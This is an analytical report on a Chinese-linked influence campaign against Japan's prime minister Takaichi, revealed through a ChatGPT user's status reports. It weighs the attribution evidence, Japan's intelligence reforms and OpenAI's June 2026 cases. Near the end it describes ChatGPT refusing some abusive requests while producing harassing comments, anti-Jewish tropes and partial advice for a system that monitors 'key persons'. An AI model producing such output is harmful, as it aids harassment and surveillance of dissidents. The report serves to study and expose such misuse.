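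China's open pressure may also have helped her. Bogusz, an analyst at the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, thinks it may have strengthened the LDP just before the vote, and Lee says that threats achieved little beyond increasing Japanese support for Takaichi. If they are right, the open pressure could have more than made up for any votes she lost to the covert posts. But a large victory after Chinese pressure does not prove that the pressure caused it, and any claim about the fake accounts' effect has the same weakness. Bernama reported during the campaign that polls already forecast a comfortable win for the coalition, and Takaichi was popular for other reasons too.

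The amount of online discussion is a better guide. Kyodo News, in a count relayed by Bernama, found 2.55 million posts on X that mentioned Takaichi in the week from 23 January. If each of the 1,000 posting accounts reported by Japan Nexus Intelligence had written ten posts about her that week, which is a guess, they would have produced 0.4 per cent of the total. She had 2.6 million followers and was "overwhelming her rivals" on social media, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026). Fake accounts with no followers were a small part of this discussion, although the number of posts does not show which ones people noticed.

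Genuine interest in the same subjects also grew. Jiji Press' *Posts Linked to Defense, Constitution Soar Just before Voting* (2026) analysed 17.83 million posts on X from 27 January to 7 February and found that posts about national security and changing the constitution increased steeply. Jiji attributed this to forecasts of a landslide, which made people think Takaichi would be able to carry out her policies. A researcher who saw more posts calling her a militarist in early February could easily mistake worried voters' posts for those of a foreign operation.

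Nikkei judged that the accounts it found had a limited impact on the election, based on how far their posts spread, but the OECD's database of AI incidents lists the same campaign as "realized harm". The database entry, *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election*, is partly AI-generated and carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It offers no evidence that anyone changed their mind, so Nikkei's judgement is more reliable.

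Some of the operators may have cared more about other audiences or later votes. In a follow-up to their first study, Yomiuri and Sakana AI found that suspected Chinese activity around the election particularly emphasized English, according to Yahoo! News' *中国 2月の衆院選時も認知戦か* (2026). An expert commenting on the findings thought the activity targeted foreign journalists and policymakers more than Japanese voters. Takaichi also wants to revise the constitution's war-renouncing clause, which would require a referendum. Lee cites a Kyodo poll from May 2026 in which 50 per cent supported a revision and 48 per cent opposed it. With opinion that evenly split, even a campaign too weak to affect a landslide election could change the result.

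Surveys can give better evidence of influence on voters than election results. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University questioned voters online between the night of the election and 10 February, and received 1,793 valid responses. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) reported that about half had seen or heard at least one of five confirmed false claims from the election campaign, and that around 80 per cent of those who encountered false information believed it. These numbers are much more worrying than the view counts of the fake accounts. But the survey covered false information from any source, and people who believe a claim may not change their vote because of it. To measure the effect of the Chinese-linked campaigns, a researcher would have to ask about claims that only those accounts had spread, and compare people who had seen them with similar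 people who had not.

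## How OpenAI tied the account to the posts and to Chinese law enforcement

The researchers who studied the election accounts had only public material, so they inferred a Chinese origin from clues such as awkward Japanese, simplified characters and location data. OpenAI had a user's private description of a campaign and then looked for that campaign in public. This was a much better starting point, but outsiders can check only what OpenAI found in public.

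### The disclosure of 25 February 2026

OpenAI published the case 17 days after Takaichi's landslide. It is the longest of the seven cases, filling the last ten of the publication's 35 pages, but only about three of those pages concern Takaichi. Most of the rest describe the harassment of Chinese dissidents, which Ben Nimmo also stressed when he briefed reporters before the release. Lyngaas's CNN story, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, quotes him as saying of the repression, "It's industrialized." The story also repeats OpenAI's comparison of the user's chats to a diary, which is a little misleading because the user was writing for their bosses.

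OpenAI describes the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which could mean a serving officer, a civilian employee, or someone at a company that works for the police. But CNN and Jiji Press both called the user an official. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* referred first to an official and then to a whole agency using ChatGPT, though it also noted that there was evidence of only one account.

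OpenAI banned the account on an unknown date between the end of October 2025, when the user asked for help with the status report, and the publication in February. Its newsletter of 25 February said it had "recently banned" the account. OpenAI's investigators were noting view counts and account restrictions between 28 and 30 November, so they had probably read the user's reports by then. They may already have closed the account, or left it open to see what else the user would paste in.

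### From the user to Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI links the account to Chinese law enforcement without publishing its reasons. Elsewhere in the same publication, it says that people in mainland China were "likely" behind a supposed Hong Kong consultancy that emailed American officials. Its reasons are that the users wrote their prompts in simplified characters, which are not typical of Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland office hours. OpenAI makes the far more specific claim about the police without qualifying it as "likely".

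OpenAI probably has more evidence than it has shown. Companies that run services like ChatGPT can usually see how someone registered, when they log in and from which network addresses. They tend to keep such details private because publishing them would help other users avoid detection.

DiResta spent years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since closed, checking Twitter's findings. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she writes that technical data such as network addresses, login patterns and device information could make Twitter confident that a network operated from China, but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

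Unlike Twitter, OpenAI could also read what the user wrote for colleagues or superiors. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Another text described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. The user also quoted a security official on an attempt to get a social media platform to remove content by sending it forged American court documents. The official thought the attempt showed potential but admitted that the operators had not completed it.

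Someone who regularly edits texts like these most likely works in the police or closely with them. But this inference relies on the user's own word about who they are, and OpenAI could not check the offline episodes. The link to law enforcement is probably right, but outsiders have to take it on trust more than any other link.

### From the status report to the posts

The evidence here is much better, mainly because almost nobody used the hashtag "right-wing symbiont" and OpenAI found it next to memes about two topics from the status report, far-right connections and tariffs. If the user had reported a common slogan such as "Takaichi must resign", finding it on X would not have tied the account to the posts.

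The accounts' creation dates clustered around late October, which fits a campaign that had just started. The dates alone are weaker evidence, because Takaichi took office on 21 October and genuine critics might have opened accounts then too. The themes are also weak evidence individually, since plenty of people in Japan thought Takaichi was too far to the right. The complaint about tariffs, for which she was not responsible, is more distinctive.

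The user brought the plan to ChatGPT in mid-October, well before the earliest post that OpenAI dates, which suggests that the user knew about the campaign in advance. The user's report naming the hashtag doesn't show this on its own, because it came at the end of October, a few days after the first known posts.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the user's other hashtags it searched for and didn't find. A few failed searches would make the status report look less reliable overall, but they wouldn't explain how the user knew this phrase. Only OpenAI can confirm that the phrase was in the report.

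### From the posts to Spamouflage

OpenAI connects the posts to Spamouflage partly because they appeared on Blogspot and Pixiv, which Meta had reported Spamouflage using. This is weak evidence, because anyone can use Blogspot for free and Pixiv is an obvious place to post cartoons meant for a Japanese audience.

A single X account provides a better connection. On 19 November 2025 it posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag and a sixth in the same style without it. Its only earlier posts were nine replies to one tweet by Teacher Li, made between 13 and 17 January 2025. Li had quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that investigates Chinese policing, and the replies insulted Li and the group and accused both of being foreign spies. One attached meme called Dinah Gardner, the group's research director, a spy. Another mocked American human rights by putting a photograph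 of the group's founder, Peter Dahlin, beside an image of the killing of George Floyd.

The account posted nine replies to one tweet, posted nothing for ten months and then returned with a Japanese hashtag that hardly anyone knew. That would be odd for a real person, even one who disliked both Takaichi and Teacher Li. It looks more like an account that an operator keeps in reserve and uses when a new assignment arrives. The targets also fit, because the ChatGPT user separately described attacks on both Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders, and earlier public reporting had tied Chinese public security forces to campaigns against both.

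Still, this is only one account, and it used the original hashtag a day after the YouTube channel had switched to the improved version, so its operator may not have been in close touch with the others. If the account belonged to a different team that had picked up the phrase, there would be little direct evidence tying the other posts to Spamouflage.

OpenAI also wrongly says Chinese police had arrested Dahlin in Beijing "a few days earlier" than the January 2025 tweets. The article it links to is from January 2016. Correcting the date doesn't affect the connection between the tweets, but it removes the suggestion that the account was reacting to fresh news about Dahlin.

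### From the user to Spamouflage

OpenAI also connected the user to Spamouflage through evidence that does not depend on the posts about Takaichi. In one prompt, the user claimed that "cyber special operations" teams had built a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to pressure them psychologically. The user called the site a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", apparently to insult the people listed on it. The same Chinese phrase was the logo of revealscum.com, a site that OpenAI had exposed and linked to Spamouflage in May 2024.

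This is a strange name for a site that publishes dissidents' private details, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the match does not prove that the user's colleagues built the site, because the site was public and OpenAI had written about it over a year before the plan against Takaichi. Somebody who followed these campaigns could have known about the site and claimed credit for it.

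The same problem affects OpenAI's other matches between the user's claims and online material. A match is stronger evidence if an outsider could hardly have known about the material. The last column of the table is a judgement based on OpenAI's descriptions.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found | Could an outsider have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | An X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" posted an obituary on 24 August 2023 | Easily, because Voice of America reported the rumour that October |
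| Operators linked Wang Dan and two other dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts on several sites, apparently from mid-2023, that always named the same three people | Yes, by searching for the names |
| Operators got the dissident Hui Bo's X account restricted and surrounded it with copies | X was restricting the account on 29 November 2025, and copies appeared above it in search results | Yes, by searching X |
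| Operators registered fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five Hui Bo accounts, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches for others | Less easily |
| Teams built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | The phrase was the logo of revealscum.com | Yes, from the site |
| The operation launched the hashtag "right-wing symbiont" | A handful of posts from late October 2025 | Hardly, because almost nobody saw them |

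The Bluesky accounts and the hashtag are therefore stronger evidence than the fake death, which got more press attention. One of the people impersonated on Bluesky was Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's main training school. OpenAI had named her as a target of the Spamouflage network in an earlier report.

Each match alone is weak evidence of who the user was, but together they make it hard to believe that the user was an outsider, because an outsider would have had to collect obscure details about at least half a dozen campaigns over more than two years.

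OpenAI connected the website to Spamouflage, which Meta tied to the police, so the site also gives some indirect support to OpenAI's description of the user. That support is limited because the connection to Spamouflage is OpenAI's own finding, and because the name covers so many accounts that different offices or companies may run different parts of it.

### The American charges of 2023

The US case against 34 Chinese police officers is useful because it comes from a source other than OpenAI or a social media company. American prosecutors described officers who did much the same work as the ChatGPT user's colleagues, including publishing a dissident's private information. According to OpenAI, the prosecutors also alleged that officers tried to "strengthen positive publicity and suppress negative public opinion". That description would also fit the plan against Takaichi, which included praise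 for Inner Mongolia.

The charges make it much more plausible that a Chinese police body would run such a campaign, but they do not identify the user. The accused were officers of the national police, while the user wrote about a provincial operation. The charges had also been public for more than two years before the Takaichi request, so someone inventing police reports could have borrowed from them. Prosecutors have not had to prove the allegations at trial.

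### Other explanations

The user may have been an official who inflated the results. Some exaggeration is quite likely, but it would cast more doubt on what the operations achieved than on who ran them. For example, some prompts claimed that the operations had got dissidents' accounts taken down. OpenAI checked three of the X accounts that the user named as targets, and all were still active on 30 November 2025, although X was restricting one. But the user also admitted setbacks, such as the removed accounts, and the hashtag shows that a real campaign existed.

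A contractor is harder to rule out. Axios reported in *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) that OpenAI had linked a campaign about American data centres to a Chinese government contractor, whose staff apparently asked ChatGPT for comic strips about electricity prices. According to DiResta, the contractor was a private technology company with provincial-level government clients. Contractors also write status reports and have a commercial reason to make them sound good.

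Investigators often struggle to tell contractors from officials. In April 2026 ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, described a campaign in which people posing as its reporters and sources tried to steal passwords and other information. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that analysed the messages, was "highly confident" that China was responsible, but could not say which agency had given the orders. It suspected that private contractors had carried out the campaign, because the attackers had put much effort into their invented characters but relied on one technical trick.

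Some of the evidence in the Takaichi case suggests that the user was not a contractor. The user wrote about "their" unit and province, compared the unit with equivalent teams elsewhere and knew about arrests. OpenAI also referred to a contractor in June, so it would presumably have done so in February if it had thought the user was one. But a company employee working inside a police office might write the same way. The police would still be the client in that case, so this would affect how the user is described more than who was responsible for the campaign.

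The user might also have had nothing to do with the hashtag, and simply seen it online and added it to the report to claim somebody else's work. This is the least convincing alternative, because the user would have had to find one of a handful of posts within days, and those posts would by chance have had to match a plan the user had already written. It is more plausible that an unconnected person picked up the phrase in November and used it. That possibility matters most for the X account that had attacked Teacher Li. The account's history makes an innocent copy unlikely, but another Chinese team could have borrowed the phrase.

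Finally, several people may have shared the account. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so an office with one working login would have had good reason to share it. The reports also covered far more work than one person could have done. OpenAI refers to one individual and could have noticed different devices or overlapping sessions, but it has published nothing about this, and little in the public evidence counts against sharing. If the account was shared, the person who asked for the status report may not have been the one whose plan ChatGPT had refused two weeks earlier. "The same user returned" would then mean only that the same account was used again. Sharing would not weaken the connection between the office and the posts.

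To stage a hoax, somebody would have had to write a long series of fake police reports, run a matching campaign on several sites and hope that OpenAI's investigators noticed. That would have taken much more work, and people who want to frame a government usually choose a more reliable way to get their forgeries read.

### China's denials

On 26 February, Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and saw no basis for the accusation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. On 27 February, she rejected the allegations as completely groundless, Jiji Press reported.

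Neither answer is in the English transcripts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026) covers the German chancellor's visit, Iran and North Korea. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2026* (2026) covers topics from fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan to ports in Panama, but does not mention OpenAI or Takaichi. The ministry evidently leaves some exchanges out. This makes it slightly easier to believe that Guo Jiakun made the remark about Inner Mongolia that an advocacy group attributed to him, though it is missing from the October transcripts.

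If both news reports have the day right, Mao went from not knowing about the matter to being sure it was false within a day. Neither report quotes her on the hashtag, the website or the user's job. Her denials are weak evidence either way, because a Foreign Ministry spokesperson would probably reject such an accusation whether or not it was true, and might know nothing about the work of a provincial police unit.

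The Chinese embassy in Washington later issued a broader denial, calling transnational repression "a completely fabricated narrative" meant to smear China. It was responding to ICIJ, which had asked about the attacks on its own network, not about the Takaichi case. The denial is hard to accept as a general statement, given how many people have described threats to themselves or their families.

### OpenAI as a witness

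OpenAI is the only source for the refusal, the status report and the description of the user. It also has a stake in how people see China's use of AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, says the company's mission is to build "democratic AI" and warns against "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It also says that one group of accounts probably targeted OpenAI itself, by falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which means the company investigated and reported on an alleged operation against itself.

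The Takaichi case fits the same argument, since an American model refused to help and Chinese models supposedly did other work for the same police teams. The newsletter that announced it was headed "AI for DC" and argued that the advantage in AI would go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", meaning the norms and safeguards. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it benefits commercially when people in Washington distrust Chinese models.

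OpenAI could still be telling the truth despite these interests, and parts of its account are inconvenient for it. It reported that the posts had almost no audience and that it could not prove or disprove all of the user's claims. It also disclosed that a person it links to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on the harassment of dissidents. Reporting the low view counts is slightly weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because they also reassure readers that nobody came to much harm, but a company that wanted only to frighten people about China could have left them out.

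OpenAI is very unlikely to have invented the story outright. It gave other researchers a hashtag to search for, and X, Google or Pixiv could have contradicted a false account. It is more plausible that OpenAI selected the most striking material or read too much into it. OpenAI also gave the wrong date for Dahlin's arrest, so its checking was not perfect. Two links in the Chinese case, to The Japan Times and the US Department of Justice, carry a tag naming ChatGPT as their source, so the investigators apparently used the chatbot for some of their research. Both sources are respectable, so the tags are no reason to doubt what the linked pages contain.

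Independent researchers used to have better ways to check such findings. DiResta recalls that in October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. The researchers found that about 84 per cent of the 705,864 tweets had no likes, and they discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution. The Stanford team's own evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not. Such cooperation largely ended after Elon Musk bought Twitter and American politicians began to attack the research as censorship.

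The public version of the Takaichi case includes screenshots and a few account details, but no comparable dataset. OpenAI could not simply release a user's conversations, but it could let a few independent researchers read the status report in confidence and say whether OpenAI's description is fair.

### What others have added since February

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed who the user was, but only the Chinese government seems to have seriously disputed the finding. Most people who mention the case accept it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that OpenAI's report "clearly demonstrates" China's active use of AI in information operations, but he was commenting on OpenAI's evidence and added none of his own.

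ICIJ cited the finding in its April article and wrote that Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to "plan and create" cyber special operations. This goes further than OpenAI did, because ChatGPT refused to help with the one plan that OpenAI describes. Kuochun Hung, the chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, had earlier noticed a ChatGPT tag in a link that an impostor sent him. The tag shows that the impostor, another suspected Chinese operator, probably used ChatGPT for research, but it doesn't help identify the user in the Takaichi case.

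Teacher Li's supporters welcomed the disclosure as proof of what he had been saying. The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* says OpenAI confirmed what overseas dissidents "have experienced for years". Li and others like him are good witnesses to the harassment because they were its targets, but they could not see who was typing into ChatGPT. The statement's figures for operators and accounts come from OpenAI, so it does not independently confirm them.

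The data centre campaign shows what firmer support might look like. Nearly three months after OpenAI described it, X announced that it had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about American AI and energy, within a larger group of about 200,000. DiResta thinks some of them belonged to the same network. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, then reconstructed part of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. X had given few details, but there were now findings from two companies and an outside researcher to compare.

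No platform has published anything similar about the campaign against Takaichi. X, Google and Pixiv could look for shared registration details among the accounts that used the hashtag, and check whether they removed almost 200 related accounts in late October 2025. These checks would test the user's story without anyone having to see the chats, but they probably wouldn't reveal whether the user was a police officer.

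## Responses in Japan and among AI companies, February to December 2026

The Japanese government is not known to have checked OpenAI's findings or added evidence. Its first reported response came on 27 February, two days after OpenAI published the case. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's main spokesperson, told a regular briefing that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy", according to the Washington Examiner. By December the government had opened a new intelligence bureau and was preparing a register of foreign agents. In their reported remarks on these measures, officials did not mention the request to ChatGPT.

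### Kihara's briefing

Khabarhub's *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026) dates the briefing to 27 January, which cannot be right if Kihara was responding to a disclosure made in late February. The official list, *Press Conferences by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026), shows that he gave two briefings on 27 February. These were his first since the news broke, because a deputy had taken both briefings the day before.

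It is less clear which "situation" Kihara meant. The Washington Examiner quotes him straight after describing the ChatGPT case, while Khabarhub applies his remarks to foreign influence operations in general. BusinessWorld carried a Reuters story about FDD's study in which Takaichi's spokesperson used almost the same words about suspicious foreign accounts posting on Japan's elections. The spokesperson called the matter a national security threat that undermined "the very foundations of democracy" and said that countermeasures were urgent. The government probably had one prepared answer for the whole subject, so Kihara's words don't show that it had accepted OpenAI's account of the October plan.

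Neither statement, as quoted, blames China. Japan has publicly attributed several cyberattacks, but The Strategist's *Protecting Japan’s national security from information operations* noted that it had not done the same for information operations, possibly because they were not usually illegal under Japanese law. On 24 March, the day after Yomiuri and Sakana AI published their study, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi called it "an impressive piece of work" but declined to assess individual investigations, according to 24watchin's *Japan Warns of China’s Expanding Cognitive Warfare*. This caution avoids another quarrel with Beijing, but it leaves Japanese voters to rely on newspapers and foreign organisations to learn who is behind a campaign.

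### The new intelligence bureau

The government had started preparing for foreign disinformation years earlier. Its National Security Strategy of December 2022, as quoted by Japan's Ministry of Defense, promised a new structure to collect and analyse disinformation from abroad. According to *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, called for stronger measures in July 2025 after reports that foreign actors had used AI and automated accounts during the upper house election.

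On the day of Kihara's briefing, the LDP approved plans for an upgraded intelligence bureau and a compulsory register of foreign agents. The party is very unlikely to have drafted these plans in response to OpenAI's disclosure, which came only two days earlier. The LDP's coalition agreement with the Japan Innovation Party, signed in October 2025, already called for intelligence reform.

The Diet enacted the first part of the reform on 27 May 2026. The law creates a national intelligence council, headed by the prime minister, and a national intelligence bureau as its secretariat. Most of the council's work concerns security and terrorism, but it will also decide a basic policy on influence operations by foreign groups, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Lower House OKs Intelligence Council Bill* (2026). The government justified the law by saying that some threats "go beyond the boundaries of government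 ministries", as Adnkronos' *Japan Upper House PanelOKs Intelligence Council Bill* (2026) reported. The October campaign would be an example, since the police might investigate the forged emails, while the foreign ministry would deal with Beijing and another ministry with the social media companies.

The coalition had no majority in the upper house and needed votes from other parties to pass the law. *Japan Enacts Bill to Establish National Intelligence Council* reports that the opposition Democratic Party for the People voted for it. Sanseito did too, according to Japan Press Weekly (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's English-language paper. The Communists and the Constitutional Democratic Party were among the parties that voted against it.

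The Communist paper objected that the new bodies would centralise personal information held by different ministries and become a command centre for government spying. The Constitutional Democrats complained that the law does not make clear how parliament will oversee intelligence work, Thairath reported. Critics also wanted the government to report to the Diet on the council at least once a year. The government's side rejected this, according to Washinmura's *Japan's Upper House Passes National Intelligence Council Bill* (2026). Instead, an upper house committee passed a legally non-binding resolution telling the government to respect privacy, collect only information relevant to its duties and stay politically neutral.

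These objections matter more for influence operations than for most intelligence work. To find foreign accounts that call Takaichi a far-right warmonger, officials have to read posts by many Japanese people who sincerely think she is one. The prime minister, who was the target in this case, also heads the council that sets the policy. A yearly report to the Diet would at least have let the opposition ask whether the government was treating its critics as foreign agents.

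Unease about the law also has historical roots. The Sunday Times (2026) reported that many Japanese welcomed the dismantling of the country's espionage organisations after the Second World War, and that people who had lived under an authoritarian regime were protective of their freedom of thought and speech. Opponents of the law protested around the country, some because they feared it would help draw Japan into a war.

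The bureau opened on 31 July. *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII* (Yeung and Asada) reported that critics had called the arrangements it replaced disjointed and ineffective. The case partly supports those critics, since the public learned of a plot against the incoming prime minister from an American company, four months after the plot began. But Japanese intelligence may have known earlier and kept quiet. Even a better-organised bureau could not have read the user's conversations with ChatGPT unless OpenAI had shared them.

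Japan may next create a foreign intelligence service, which RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* says is expected in 2027. Agents recruited inside China could in principle find out who ordered a campaign, which a list of fake accounts or a ChatGPT log is unlikely to show.

### A register of foreign agents

The register is the proposal most relevant to the October plan. On 26 October 2026, members of an expert panel pointed out that Japan has no law on people who hide their ties to a foreign government while trying to shape public opinion, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*. The government presented its proposal for the register at the same meeting and hopes to submit a bill to the Diet as early as spring 2027.

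Japan's government is considering requiring people and organisations that collect information or run influence operations for a foreign government to register, according to *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026), a Jiji Press story. Staff of consultancies, think tanks and advertising agencies doing this work would have to register before they contacted public servants, spread information that could affect an election, or provided money or other benefits. The government intends to punish those who fail to register and registered agents who lie about their identity or make threats.

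Little of this would have stopped the campaign against Takaichi. Its operators apparently worked in a Chinese province and used false names, so they would not have registered, and Japanese police could not easily have arrested them. The law might have applied to the Japanese influencers whom the user claimed to have approached, if any had knowingly agreed to help. But as far as anyone knows, they did not work for a consultancy or an advertising agency, and no national election was due in October 2025. Whether the law would cover them depends on how broadly the government writes it.

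A register could be more useful against the companies hired for these operations. If a foreign government hired a Tokyo advertising firm to recruit influencers, the firm would have to disclose its client or break the law. This is a realistic possibility because Chinese state agencies already buy online influence work from private companies in China, though no such advertising firm has appeared in the Takaichi case.

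A duty to register could restrict free speech if publishing something were enough to trigger it. A think tank that takes a foreign ministry's money and writes about a Japanese election might have to declare itself a foreign agent, even if its researchers reached their conclusions independently. It could still publish, but readers might dismiss an accurate argument because of the label, and some organisations might avoid the subject. However, readers have a good reason to want to know who paid. A narrow definition of acting "on behalf of" a government would reduce the risk for independent researchers, but would also make it easier for a client to conceal its role through informal arrangements.

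### What the platforms did

The social media companies have said little publicly about the October posts. The only figure for removals at the time, almost 200 accounts, comes from the user's status report. X's restrictions on hostile accounts before the February election are better documented, because Nikkei checked the accounts itself. Google's threat intelligence group told Reuters that Spamouflage was the most prolific pro-China influence operation it was tracking in early 2026. It did not discuss the "right-wing symbiont" channel on YouTube or the blog on Blogspot. Pixiv is not known to have commented on the cartoons.

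Since April 2025, Japanese law has required large platforms to respond promptly to people who say that a post violates their rights, for example by defaming them. Takaichi might have used this procedure against a picture that falsely showed her with the leader of Issuikai, but not against complaints about overpriced rice, which defame nobody. The law does not require platforms to look for foreign operators.

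The Strategist warned that under voluntary commitments, companies might not act until a government asks them to, and favoured regulation that would force them to moderate more content. But most of the October campaign's themes were lawful opinions that many Japanese people shared, so a rule about content would either miss the posts or remove genuine criticism too. A rule about deceptive accounts would fit better and still let real voters post the same words.

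Lee writes that after the election, a cross-party group in the Diet questioned social media companies about disinformation and online abuse. Lee thinks such meetings have improved understanding, but that it is not yet clear whether Japan's countermeasures work against China.

### Official communication and chatbots

Motegi also promised to use AI to gather and analyse more information, and to explain Japan's position abroad more actively, including on social media. Other parts of the government had begun to describe the problem in similar terms. A 27 April 2026 paper from Japan's National Security Secretariat lists responding to "cognitive warfare" (attempts to influence how people think) among the country's growing security challenges. The Defence Ministry's AI policy of late November includes disinformation among the risks of misuse, though it mainly covers the ministry's own use of AI,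 according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026).

On 23 October 2026, the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a foreign policy think tank in Tokyo, published *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era*, subtitled "Government Strategic Communications That May Fail to Reach Generative AI". The paper raises the concern that better official communication may not be enough if people get their information from chatbots.

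A chatbot answers from its training data and often from pages it finds online. Suppose someone in Brazil asks one what Takaichi said about Taiwan. If Chinese state media have published their version in many languages and the Japanese transcript is hard to find, the chatbot has more Chinese material to draw on. That person could then get Beijing's description of her remarks without ever visiting a Chinese website or seeing a fake account.

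It is unclear how often this happens. DeepSeek's models repeated more of Beijing's misleading narratives than American models did in CAISI's tests, but that difference could come from the developers' choices as well as from what is available online. The October posts were probably too few to affect any model's answers. Beijing's open campaign is more likely to influence them, because Chinese embassies and news agencies publish a great deal of text under their own names. If JIIA's concern is justified, counting the people who saw a post would miss part of its possible effect.

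JIIA's *Conventional disinformation countermeasures in Western countries likely to be re-evaluated* (2025) had already recommended "prebunking", which means warning people about false claims or methods of manipulation before they encounter them. It suggested that Japan could study how falsehoods spread during past earthquakes and other disasters, and use the results to prepare for elections. According to the paper, such preparation would probably work better than correcting false claims afterwards, now that AI can produce them so easily.

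Prebunking would have worked against only parts of the plan. The government could have warned Diet members to expect forged complaints from foreign residents. It could hardly have warned voters against complaints about the cost of living, because prices had risen. If Takaichi's own government had warned that foreigners were behind the complaints about prices, it might have looked like an attempt to silence critics.

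Independent researchers and civic groups might be more credible messengers. In *Japan's policy responses to foreign disinformation campaigns*, Kuwahara (2026) identifies three main weaknesses in Japan's response: the limited range of people and organisations involved, a vague definition of disinformation, and biased perceptions of the problem. Kuwahara (2025) also found that the government's measures focused too heavily on foreign campaigns.

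Lee gives an example of how the government's own failures help Beijing. When Japan deployed missiles in Kumamoto, in the south-west, the prefecture's governor first heard from the media that the equipment was coming. Residents demanded public briefings. China's official news agency, Xinhua, then published three articles within 24 hours highlighting a protest of perhaps 20 to 30 people in Tokyo, and two of Japan's most popular digital news services republished one of them in Japanese. Xinhua's coverage probably reached more Japanese readers than the October memes. Because Xinhua published it openly, removing fake accounts would not have stopped it, but briefing residents earlier might have helped.

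### OpenAI's June 2026 report

In June, OpenAI described two more groups of ChatGPT accounts from China. Both were more ambitious than the user in the Takaichi case, because they had ChatGPT write posts as well as edit paperwork. OpenAI banned the accounts and named the groups "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" after their main subjects.

The first group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about an electricity auction, then posted them on X next to links to real news stories. It also asked for code to automate logins to several platforms. The second group asked for cartoons and batches of short comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its users specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

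The table compares what ChatGPT refused and provided in each case.

| | Takaichi case | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely users | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | A social media team at a private company with provincial government clients | People who used police terminology, employer unknown |
| What ChatGPT refused | Advice on the smear campaign | Personal attacks on Teacher Li | Nothing that OpenAI describes as a refusal |
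| What ChatGPT provided | Probably edits to status reports | Comments, images and work reports | Comments, cartoons, work reports and advice on storing surveillance data |
| Reach | At most 108 views on Pixiv | No meaningful spread beyond the operation | Category One on the Breakout Scale |

As in the Takaichi case, the requests that ChatGPT refused were recognisable as abuse, but OpenAI's safeguards did not block all such requests. The first group could not get ChatGPT to write insults against Teacher Li, while the second used it to generate comments that harassed Chinese dissidents and spread anti-Jewish tropes. OpenAI does not explain the difference, which could come from the wording, the model or the users' persistence.

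ChatGPT also gave a partial answer to a request for a system that would monitor "key persons" on social media. It produced about 500 words on managing and storing data but left out how to collect it. This was better than giving a full design, but an outright refusal would have been safer, because someone who already had a way to collect posts would still have found the answer useful.

Both groups gave investigators a lot of information. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood websites with coordinated comments. The first group uploaded a report on its aims and how to set up accounts that platforms would not detect. As in the Takaichi case, the documents revealed more about the organisation than the posts did.

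Posts written by ChatGPT are also easier to trace than a campaign that ChatGPT only helped describe, because investigators can search public sites for the exact words or picture without depending on an odd hashtag. In the second case, they found a ChatGPT-written post on X that other suspicious accounts had shared. Those accounts were also spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, and none seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The post helped investigators connect the accounts to an operation that they would not have found from the accounts alone.

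This is a weak argument for letting a model write propaganda. The posts were already public when OpenAI traced them, and the company can only count the operations it catches. OpenAI does not say how long the accounts were active before it banned them. The better lesson from the June cases is that a company has to look at accounts over time as well as individual requests.

X appears to have suspended one set of related accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, much like those in the campaign against Takaichi.

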